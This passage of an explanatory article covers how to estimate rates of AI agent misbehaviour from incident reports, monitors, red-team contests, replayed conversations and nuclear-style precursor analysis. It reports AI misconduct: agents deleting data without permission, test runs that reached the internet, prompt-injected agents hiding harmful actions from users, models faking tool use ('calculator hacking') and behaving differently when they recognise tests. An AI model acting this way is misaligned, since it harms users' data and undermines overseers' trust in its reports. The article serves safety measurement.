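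The July review was meant to cover every run that could have reached the internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to search for those runs because, it says, there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts, which the company came across in August while assembling material for METR, the testing nonprofit. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026.

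The transcripts of the fourth incident were never in the set under review, so no reviewer had read them and judged them harmless. The figure of 141,006 was therefore too low as a measure of exposure, and three was too low as a count of incidents. A rate calculated in July would have had errors in both the numerator and the denominator, and any test of how well the reviewers read transcripts would have missed the problem.

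Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, as well as records from training. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others at least as severe.

The rate should be calculated per run that had working internet access when it should have had none. Dividing the four incidents by all 481 million transcripts gives fewer than one per 100 million, but most of those transcripts may have offered no opportunity for this kind of incident. Dividing by the 9.2 million transcripts that contain a web address gives a rate 52 times higher, but a web address doesn't prove that the connection was open.

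The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging. But with only four incidents, the 95% interval for the share of incidents the search finds runs from 40% to 100%. At the low end, finding four could mean that ten happened. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search and would presumably have noticed if the search had missed them, so the result is weaker evidence than the same result from someone who didn't know about them.

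METR may be able to run an independent search for incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets it interview staff. If METR selects its own transcripts and searches them without using Anthropic's results, the overlap between their findings would give a fairer estimate of what both have missed.

### When nobody knows the reporting rate

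Many developers will have reports and a session count but no second source or planted cases. They can still work out a range for how often the behaviour happens. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists the economist Charles Manski's bounds among the methods that could help test its risk model on incident databases. This approach starts with the range that the data alone support and adds one assumption at a time, so readers can see how much each assumption narrows it.

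The table below shows this for the invented developer, ignoring chance variation and counting at most one deletion per session. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Evidence or assumption added | Fewest deletions | Most deletions |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 staff reports describe real, separate events | 24 | 2,000,000 |
| So do the monitor's 90 confirmed flags | 96 | 2,000,000 |
| Staff report at least 5% of deletions | 96 | 480 |
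| Staff report flagged deletions at least as readily as missed ones | 120 | 480 |
| The odds ratio between the two sources is at most 5 | 120 | 216 |

The data alone leave a very wide range. Most of the narrowing comes from assuming that staff report at least 5% of deletions, and that figure needs to be justified. The median reporting rate in the drug studies was 6%, so 5% is not especially cautious. If a manager thinks the real share might be 1%, the upper limit in the third row becomes 2,400, and no statistical method will settle the disagreement. Planting some deletions in test folders and counting how many staff report would help settle it.

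A developer might reasonably publish the range of 120 to 216, or about 6 to 11 per 100,000 sessions, with the assumptions beside it. The single figure of 6 is the bottom of that range, so publishing it alone would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

Bounds can also be put on trends. Staff reports of deletions rose from 12 to 24 between the two quarters. If the share of deletions that staff report could have as much as halved or doubled in that time, the number of deletions could have stayed the same, quadrupled, or risen by any amount in between. The number could have fallen only if the reported share more than doubled. Planting the same set of deletions every quarter and counting how many staff report would show whether that happened.

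## What red-team and bug-bounty findings say about ordinary use

Reports, monitors and planted cases can produce a rate only once people are using a model. Before release, a developer mostly has results from people trying to make the model fail. Suppose the invented developer's red team makes 300 attempts to get an agent to delete data without permission, and 45 succeed. That 15% success rate is not an estimate of the share of customers' sessions that will end in lost files.

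### Why a search gives neither a rate nor a ceiling

The testers chose those 300 attempts. With the same agent, the success rate would have been higher if they had kept repeating whatever worked, and lower if they had spent the week on attempts that were unlikely to succeed.

The failure rate in ordinary use could be higher than 15%, even though ordinary users aren't trying to make the agent fail, because testers only look for failures they have thought of, under conditions they have time to set up. For example, a 20-minute test can't reveal that an agent forgets a restriction after nine hours of work. An attacker who already knows what works can also exceed 15%, because that rate is an average over good and bad attempts.

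*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which people hid instructions in emails, web pages and code that an agent would read. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful and, usually, keep its final answer from revealing this to the user. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because contestants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to provoke. Real attackers usually know less, so more of their attempts will probably fail.

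The same study shows that attacks can succeed more often than a model's average rate in the contest. During the contest, 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. When the researchers later ran 2,679 attacks that had already worked against at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, the figure rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the contest's percentages as measures of security in real deployment.

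### Two large contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of an earlier, larger contest on the same platform, which belongs to the security company Gray Swan AI.

| | Contest reported in 2025 | Contest reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
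| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Success rate with another denominator | 12.7% of user sessions | 12.8% of entries sent for judging |

The last two rows describe the same successes. A session in the first contest could contain several attempts, and contestants in the second could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Most of the difference between 12.7% in one contest and 3.2% in the other comes from the denominator, so it doesn't show that agents had become much harder to attack.

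Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person contributed 63 successes with nearly identical attacks, across 21 scenarios and nine models. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the success rates themselves, because the organisers hid the models' names and most models each had 130 to 160 attackers. The researchers found no clear link between the attack success rate against a model and how many people had attacked it.

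Developers and testers also often report whether anyone broke a model at all. In the earlier contest, every model failed at least once in every type of scenario. In the later one, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37. This measure depends heavily on how many attempts people make. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts and 99% after 1,000.

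### What testers need to record

A developer can use a finding to fix the model even if nothing else was recorded. To use a set of findings as evidence of how often misbehaviour occurs, the developer also needs to know how people searched for it.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every attempt, including failures | 45 successes could have come from 300 attempts or 30,000 |
| Hours spent | A script can make more attempts in an hour than a person makes in a month |
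| Each tester's skill and experience with the model | Ten beginners who find nothing are weak evidence that an expert would find nothing |
| Access | A tester who can read the agent's instructions has an advantage over most outsiders |
| What earned money | Paying for every success encourages repeats, while paying only the first finder discourages them |
| What testers saw of each other's work | Copied findings look like independent confirmation |
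| How often a success recurs | The same attack may work every time or once in 50 tries |

Failed attempts can easily go unrecorded, because testers usually write up what worked. Whether a successful attack works again also matters. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

If an automated tester can rewind a conversation and try a different message, one attempt can have several branches, and the agent may misbehave in only one of them. The record should show whether the agent misbehaved in the final branch, whether it did so in any branch, and in what share of branches it did so.

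### Effort, pay and newcomers

Research on software bug bounties suggests that the number of bugs found depends on how many people look for them. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies. The number of bugs found was proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so programmes with twice as many researchers found slightly more than twice as many bugs.

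Discoveries also varied with a programme's age, typically peaking within weeks of the launch and then declining roughly as 1 ÷ *t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme receives about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first. But discoveries stayed nearly steady at Twitter, and at VKontakte, a Russian social network, they peaked months after the programme began.

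Individual bug hunters ran out of finds much faster than programmes did. Rewards rose for later bugs, but the chance of finding another fell faster. On Maillart and colleagues' measure of expected payoff, reaching a tenth bug in the same programme was worth about a third as much as finding the first. Across all programmes, the payoff rose slightly, so bug hunters had good reason to switch programmes. Each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month. Programmes that paid more received more reports, but this link disappeared when Maillart and colleagues controlled for each programme's fixed characteristics, so it is unclear how much the money itself mattered.

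A developer whose red team found 20 problems in its first month and eight in its third may have a safer model or a team that has run out of ideas. To investigate which, it could give newcomers the same number of hours, or ask the existing team to spend a day on the old version as a comparison. The HackerOne data can't separate the two explanations because nobody recorded how long researchers had searched.

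In the later AI contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no such slowdown. This doesn't contradict the bounty research, because companies fix the bugs they pay for, whereas a contestant could reuse a successful template in another scenario. Successes could therefore keep growing even if people had stopped finding new kinds of failure.

### When machines write the reports

AI tools have recently made it much easier both to search for security flaws and to pretend to have searched. The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet, used to pay for security reports. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders didn't help much, since they could open new accounts. The project ended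 its bounty in early 2026 because it was receiving too many poor machine-written reports.

The quality of reports improved soon afterwards. In his blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that curl had recently been receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, and that nearly all of them involved AI. About 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, which matched or exceeded the share in 2024, before the flood. He expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, a record.

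Curl's record number of vulnerabilities probably came from better tools for finding existing flaws, not from deteriorating code, since developers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. An AI developer should expect a similar rise in the number of failures found when its red team starts searching with a stronger model. The developer could rerun the new search on an older version of its agent to find out how much of the increase comes from the tool.

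Stenberg also noticed that detailed duplicate reports had become common. Ten people who ask the same AI tool to look for flaws may all get the same answer, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent discoveries.

### How often two people find the same flaw

The overlap between independent testers' findings helps show how many failures they missed, just as the overlap between staff reports and monitor flags did for deletions. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, uses the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard a flaw is to find.

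*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) collected 2,679 mostly serious vulnerabilities and checked how many had been reported by more than one party. It compared the results with RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of flaws that a private research group had kept secret.

| Flaws studied | Number | Share found again |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
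| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |
| RAND's private collection | 207 | 5.8% within a year |

The gap is wider over short periods. RAND put rediscovery within 90 days at under 1%, while Herr and colleagues found 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android after three months. They dispute RAND's figures, pointing out that its data are secret and that only about 127 of the flaws RAND studied had accurate dates.

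But the two studies also measured different things. RAND studied one group's collection of flaws, which was meant to resemble a government's arsenal, and asked whether anyone else would make those flaws public. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that two parties had reported to the software's maker. Flaws worth keeping for an attack may be harder to find than those in a public bug tracker, so both figures could be right for their own collections. Data from the bounty company Bugcrowd fit this explanation, since people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe bugs but 28.1% of those in the next tier.

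In the first version of *Taking Stock*, Herr and colleagues relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, but some of these marked repeat reports from one person or from Google's own automated testing. Removing them lowered the rate. Other errors make the rate too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw after the software's maker has published a fix. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them.

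Herr and colleagues also could not establish that the repeated discoveries were independent, since researchers watch what others publish and then look in the same places. A rediscovery rate measured in software would be a poor guide for an AI developer anyway, because the rate varies so much between four pieces of software in one study.

### Estimating what nobody has found

The developer can instead use repeat findings from its own red team. The team's 45 successes fall into 20 failure modes. Testers found nine modes once, three twice and the other eight more than twice.

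The first useful figure is the chance that the next success will reveal a new mode. Take away each of the 45 successes in turn, and ask whether the other 44 include its mode. For the nine modes seen once, they don't. Statisticians therefore estimate the chance as:

**modes seen once ÷ all successes = 9 ÷ 45 = 20%**

This is the Good–Turing estimate. Since 15% of attempts succeed, about 3% of further attempts should reveal a new mode. The developer can use that figure to decide whether to test for another week.

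Estimating how many modes remain requires a different formula, which the statistician Anne Chao developed and biologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed:

**unseen modes = (modes seen once)² ÷ (2 × modes seen twice) = 81 ÷ 6 = 13.5, or about 14**

This method follows from a simple case in which testers hit each of *M* modes an average of λ times. If hits are independent and rare, the expected numbers of modes seen zero, one and two times are *M*e^(−λ), *M*λe^(−λ) and *M*(λ² ÷ 2)e^(−λ). Squaring the second expression and dividing by twice the third gives the first. Real modes differ in how easily testers hit them, which tends to make the true number of unseen modes larger than the estimate. The estimate of 14 unseen modes is therefore best read as a minimum, which puts the total at about 34 or more.

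This minimum is also unstable. If the testers had one more success using a mode they had seen only once, there would be eight modes seen once and four seen twice, and the estimate would drop from 14 to 8. Changing what counts as a separate mode can have a similar effect. Software security faces the same problem, and Llansó and McNeil's *Estimating Software Vulnerability Counts in the Context of Cyber Risk Assessments* combines several data sources to estimate what proportion of a system's flaws are still undiscovered.

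Copying distorts the estimates more. Suppose testers share a message board, and colleagues repeat five of the nine rare findings three times each. This adds 15 successes, for a total of 60, but no new modes. Only four modes now have a single success. The estimated chance of a new mode falls from 20% to 7%, and the estimated number of unseen modes falls from 14 to about 3. Repeating known findings has made the search look nearly complete.

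If a bounty pays only the first person to report a mode, the error reverses. Others who find the mode don't report it, so almost every mode in the record has one success. The Chao estimate is then far too high, or requires dividing by zero if no mode has exactly two successes.

The developer can reduce both problems by having testers work separately at first and paying them for independent repeats. It should then count how many testers found each mode, not how many times they triggered it. Testers who relied on the same AI tool might have to count as one. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because the 63 nearly identical successes remained after Dziemian and colleagues did so. Even a well-run count covers only the modes these testers could have reached with their tools, access and time.

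### From test conditions to ordinary sessions

To convert the red team's success rate into a rate for ordinary use, the developer has to estimate how often ordinary sessions resemble the tests. If one session in 10,000 does, then:

**15% × 1 in 10,000 = 1.5 deletions per 100,000 sessions**

The converted red-team rate of 1.5 deletions per 100,000 sessions implies 30 deletions over the quarter's 2,000,000 sessions, but the overlap between staff reports and the monitor suggested about 120, or 6 per 100,000. Both estimates could be right, because the conversion covers only sessions that resemble the tests. The other 90 deletions would have happened under conditions that the red team never tried, so 1.5 per 100,000 is not an upper limit on the overall rate.

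The first factor in the conversion is fairly solid. 45 successes in 300 attempts is a rate of 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 20% from sampling error alone. The second factor is much less certain. If staff read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and find one that resembles the tests, the 95% interval for that share is about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. Multiplying that interval by 15% gives 0.04 to 8.4 deletions per 100,000 sessions. This range does not include uncertainty about which sessions count as resembling the tests.

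That question can change the answer too. Say that 200 of the attempts used hostile instructions hidden in files, with 40 successes, while the other 100 used vague requests to tidy up, with five. If hidden instructions occur in one session in 100,000 and such vague requests in nine, the calculation becomes:

**(20% × 1) + (5% × 9) = 0.65 deletions per 100,000 sessions**

The overall success rate is still 15%, and one session in 10,000 still resembles a test. The result is less than half as large because the red team spent most of its time on the rarer condition. Developers should therefore do the conversion separately for each condition and add up the results.

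The share of sessions that involve a deliberate attack can also change suddenly. Once a working attack becomes public, many people may try it without going through the versions that fail. Past traffic therefore can't show how common such sessions will be next month.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

Even if test queries are representative, a small test will miss rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these failures from queries that had not yet produced one. They used the fact that a model's answers to the same query vary. A query that produces a safe answer on one try might produce a dangerous one once in 1,000 tries.

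They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, *p*. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate *p* for each test query, either by asking it many times or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer directly.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest. In the extreme tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score should fall roughly along a straight line.
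3. Fit the line and extend it. A test with 1,000 queries can then give a forecast of how dangerous the worst query in 100,000 will be.

Small probabilities add up even when no query is especially dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical model. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have missed by much more than the average. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time with the method, compared with 72% for the simpler model.

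Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer from 1,000 test queries had an average error equivalent to a factor of 20. Forecasts of the share of queries that would often elicit a dangerous keyword had smaller errors, equivalent to a factor of six or seven. These errors are large, but a developer that has seen no failures would otherwise have little basis for any estimate.

The tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when real users ask different things. Their method therefore predicts the results of a larger test from a smaller one, but it does not make the developer's "1 in 10,000" any less uncertain.

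### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a test built from real conversations. The researchers took a random sample of conversations with an existing model, removed the last answer from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another language model then labelled the misbehaviour. Because the sample was random, they could use the share of bad answers directly as a forecast of the rate after release.

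Researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 types of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Across the releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

The comparison with OpenAI's usual tests is especially relevant to red teaming because those tests use prompts that have previously made models misbehave. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases. The usual tests did so in seven, about as many as would be expected from guessing.

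Assuming that rates would not change was a tougher benchmark. Williams and colleagues beat it in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but not on average. They did better in the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, beating it in eight, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

Their worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in its own conversations. This kept the model and the conversations the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the test set-up. The set-up was the main source of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect set-up, the worst error would have been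 about 2.5-fold.

So the change in what users asked, which Jones and colleagues had left out, mattered less than expected. But this result comes from successive versions of one chat product. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, and they caution that new abilities could change how people use a model.

Replaying conversations also makes tests harder to recognise, which matters because a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

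Agents are harder to replay, since letting an unreleased agent delete real files would cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had no extra information, another model mistook the imitation for real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

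Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they bear little resemblance to agents' work. An outsider could use this data to compare chatbots, but shouldn't rely on it to estimate how often an agent deletes files.

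Even with the best data, replaying a million conversations gives only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. The invented developer could replay sessions with wide deletion permissions at ten times their normal frequency, then count each resulting deletion as a tenth of one. The developer could then estimate how often deletions happen in ordinary use, which a red team's choice of attempts doesn't allow. Replaying still can't reveal a failure that depends on a tool or permission that no earlier session had.

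## Estimating rare serious harm from frequent minor failures

The invented developer estimates that its agents delete data without permission about 120 times a quarter. Suppose none of these deletions has ever caused a permanent loss. The developer would still like to know how likely such a loss is. Safety engineers have worked on this kind of problem for about 90 years. They first assumed a fixed ratio of minor to serious accidents, which proved unreliable, and nuclear regulators later found a better method.

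### Heinrich's triangle

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents with no injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, call the triangle's assumptions a cornerstone of workplace safety. If the 300-to-1 ratio held for AI agents, 120 deletions a quarter would mean a major loss every two or three quarters.

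*New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (2010) separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, that minor injuries are more common than serious ones, is usually true but not very useful. Critics mostly attack the second, that reducing minor injuries will reduce serious ones in proportion. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) tried to dispel what he considered myths in safety practice. According to Yorio and Moore, he argued that deaths and severe injuries often happen without any warning from lesser incidents.

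In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a former safety director at General Motors said he noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to those that caused sprains and strains. He said senior managers were hard to persuade because they believed in the triangle.

Nobody can check Heinrich's original ratio because his data no longer exist. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* found that the proportions of minor, moderate and severe outcomes varied markedly in studies of medication errors and in emergency department records. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found that minor and severe accidents shared causes and another that found they didn't.

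Airline figures from 1997, hosted by NEXTOR (2019), an aviation research group, are also evidence against the triangle. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents and incidents per 100,000 US domestic flights doubled, while a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell by two-thirds. Among major US airlines between 1990 and early 1996, those with more incidents had a slightly lower death risk (a correlation of −0.10, or −0.34 when counting only serious accidents). Fatal crashes are so rare that chance could easily produce correlations of this size, but the figures give no reason to think that an airline with few incidents is safer.

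### Better evidence from mines

The best evidence for the triangle comes from American mines. In *Heinrich Revisited*, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) followed 27,466 mines from 2000 to 2012, during which there were 668 fatal events. They checked whether a mine's less serious incidents in one year predicted a fatal event there the next year.

| One more of these in a year | Probability of a fatal event next year | After adjusting for hours worked |
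|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 8% higher | 2% higher |
| Injury needing treatment but no time off | 19% higher | About 1% higher, not significant |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 10% higher | About 1% higher, not significant |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times as high | 37% higher |

Most of the predictive power disappears after the adjustment for hours worked, because a mine where people work more hours has more accidents of every kind. Moore and colleagues point out that this adjustment may also remove some of the real effect, so they treat the two columns as upper and lower limits. Near misses still predict deaths slightly at the lower limit.

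But the near misses and the deaths mostly had different causes. Roof falls made up 73% of near misses and 9% of deaths. Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors, caused 29% of deaths but only 0.4% of near misses. A manager who relied on near misses to decide what to fix would have spent money on preventing roof falls rather than haulage accidents.

Some of this difference comes from the reporting rules. American mines have to report every unplanned roof fall, even when it injures nobody, but they don't have to report a truck narrowly missing a worker, so the data can't show how many such misses there were. Moore and colleagues also had too few deaths to repeat the analysis for each cause.

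For an AI developer, this suggests that a team with many small failures deserves a closer look. It doesn't justify dividing the number of small failures by 300 or assuming that the next disaster will resemble them.

### How precursor analysis works

In 1978 a review panel advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make more use of operating data. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to learn about reactor meltdowns from events that had fallen well short of one. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) explains the method, which is used to assess how close each event came to damaging the reactor's core.

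1. *Select the events.* Plants must report certain faults and shutdowns to the NRC. A contractor compares each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of an emergency cooling system, and discards the rest.
2. *Mark what failed.* An analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant and changes it to match the event. If the plant lost outside power, that now has a probability of 1, and any safeguard that failed counts as failed.
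3. *Calculate the chance that the rest would fail.* The other safeguards keep their usual failure probabilities. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, given what went wrong. Sometimes inspectors find broken equipment that nothing had called on yet. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.
4. *Apply thresholds.* The NRC calls an event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, an important precursor at one in 10,000, and a significant precursor at one in 1,000, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*.
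5. *Add up the results.* The NRC sums the probabilities for a year and divides by the number of years that all reactors together were in operation.

For example, in 1996 a transformer at the Catawba plant shorted out during a storm and cut off outside power. Both emergency generators started, but a breaker failed to connect one of them to its circuit, and operators took almost two and a half hours to close the breaker. The reactor was not damaged. The NRC put the conditional probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000, which made the event a significant precursor.

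The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows that the method filtered out most reports. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024. The first screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. An inspection identified a tenth precursor.

The report also shows why weighing events is better than counting them, since a count treats every event as equally serious. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them carried about 65% of the total risk. In NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019), which covers 292 precursors over 20 years, about 24% of the risk came from one event, the discovery in 2002 of several simultaneous faults at the Davis-Besse plant, including damage to the lid of the reactor vessel.

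A yearly total is unstable when one or two events make up most of it. NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* compares the total with estimates from reactor risk models only to the nearest order of magnitude. The method also needs a model of the plant with a failure probability for every important part. AI developers have nothing comparable, so they'd have to start with something much cruder.

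### An event tree for deleted data

An event tree is a crude model of this kind that follows a failure through each safeguard in turn. At the hypothetical developer, a deletion becomes an unrecoverable loss only if the data had no backup and belonged to a critical system, and nobody noticed in time to recover it from the disk.

| Step | Share that goes on to the next step | Deletions left per quarter |
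|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes data without permission | – | 120 |
| There is no backup | 0.05 | 6 |
| The data belong to a critical system | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Nobody notices in time | 0.1 | 0.012 |

**120 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.012 unrecoverable losses a quarter**

That is about one loss every 21 years, a far lower rate than Heinrich's ratio gave. The tree is also more useful than a ratio because it shows what the developer could change. Halving either the share of data without a backup or the number of deletions would halve the expected losses.

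The multiplication is only valid if each share is measured among the deletions that reached that step. The 0.02 has to be the share of critical systems among deletions *with no backup*. If the developer measured it across all deletions, the developer has assumed that critical systems are backed up as often as other systems.

### Safeguards that fail together

Now suppose that the critical systems are the ones that lack backups, perhaps because their databases are too large or change too quickly to copy easily. Critical systems still account for 2% of all deletions, but they account for 20% of the deletions with no backup. The second factor becomes 0.2:

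**120 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 unrecoverable losses a quarter**

The developer should now expect a loss about every two years. The agents have not changed, and measuring each safeguard on its own would still show that 6 of the 120 deletions hit data without a backup and 2.4 hit critical systems. Those two groups hardly overlap in the first version, but in the second version half of the deletions on critical systems hit data without a backup.

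This is dependence between safeguards, and it can matter more than anything else in the calculation. If critical systems had neither backups nor anyone watching them, all 2.4 deletions would end in a loss, which is 200 times the first result. The number of deletions matters much less. Using the higher estimate of 216 a quarter instead of 120 would raise the first result only from 0.012 to 0.022.

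At the Salem nuclear plant in 1983, either of two breakers should have been able to shut the reactor down automatically. Both failed to open because the same type of latch mechanism had jammed in each, and operators shut the reactor down manually about three seconds later. The breakers failed together twice, three days apart. If each breaker failed once in 1,000 attempts and the failures were unrelated, both would fail together once in a million attempts. If one failure in ten came from a shared defect, both would fail together about once in 10,000.

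Safeguards on AI systems can share a weakness in many ways. An agent with permission to delete a folder may also have permission to delete its backup. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may misjudge a command in the same way. If the agent reports that a task went well, the person who would have noticed the missing files may not check.

The developer can't learn much about dependence by waiting for incidents, because only about six deletions a quarter affect data without a backup. If one of those six involved a critical system, the 95% interval for the true share would run from 0.4% to 64%. The developer would do better to list its critical systems and try restoring each one from backup, which doesn't require an agent to delete anything.

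### Counting the same risk twice

Adding up the results of precursor analysis can inflate the total. In the version of the example with independent safeguards, an analyst might score all 120 deletions one at a time, before checking which systems they hit. Each of the six deletions without a backup gets 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Together they come to 0.012, which is already the whole expected loss, so any positive score for the other 114 makes the total too high.

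The analyst then reasons that the backups for the other 114 deletions could have been missing too. This adds 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001 for each deletion, or 0.0114 in all. The total is now 0.0234, almost twice the right answer, because the analyst has counted the chance of a missing backup twice, once through the deletions that had no backup and again through those that did.

Ignoring every score below 0.001 would correct the total here, but that won't always work. The individual scores are still useful for deciding which deletion to investigate first.

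The NRC's plant models already allow for the chance that equipment is out of service for maintenance, so the NRC warns analysts who enter a real maintenance outage to make sure the model doesn't count it twice. Similarly, if two pumps were each broken for three months and the periods overlapped by six weeks, the analyst assesses those six weeks as a joint failure and the remaining time separately.

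Faults that last for years are harder to assign to a year. If the NRC discovers in 2011 that a fault dates from 2007, it counts the full yearly risk in each of the five years, although the fault was present for only part of the first and last. The NRC accepts that this overestimates the risk. Because newly discovered faults are added to earlier years, a past year's total can rise long after the year has ended. For that reason, an older NRC report ruled out using the totals directly to establish trends, although the 2018 and 2024 annual reports do test them for trends. An AI developer that finds an old permissions error would have to revise its totals for earlier quarters in the same way.

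### Near misses that look like successes

Suppose an agent deletes a critical database that has no backup, and an engineer happens to notice within minutes and recovers it. Two of the three safeguards failed, and the third fails one time in ten, so a manager would be wrong to conclude that the safeguards worked. On the developer's original figures, this near miss carries as much expected loss as eight average quarters.

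The good outcome is also weak evidence that the last safeguard is reliable. A rescue was 90% likely if engineers miss 10% of such deletions and 50% likely if they miss half, so one rescue favours the lower miss rate by only 1.8 to 1.

Under the NRC's method, analysts estimate how likely operators were to fail even when the operators rescued the situation. In 2010 a fire at the Robinson plant interrupted the cooling of seals on the reactor's pumps, and the operators restored it after 13 minutes, roughly when the seals might have started to leak. The analysts still gave the operators' attempt an 80% chance of failing.

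A study of data from 1990 to 2007, described in Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), found that airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that had already caused accidents. They may have learned little from other near misses. The researchers connect this with the "normalization of deviance", in which a risky practice becomes routine because it has not yet caused harm.

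An AI developer has few past disasters from which to learn which categories matter, so it is likely to overlook more of them. One remedy is to record each near miss with the probability that it would have ended badly, and to have managers review the list with the highest probabilities first. The rescued database would then appear at the top with a probability of 0.1, above hundreds of deletions that caused more trouble at the time.

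### Separating failures from harm

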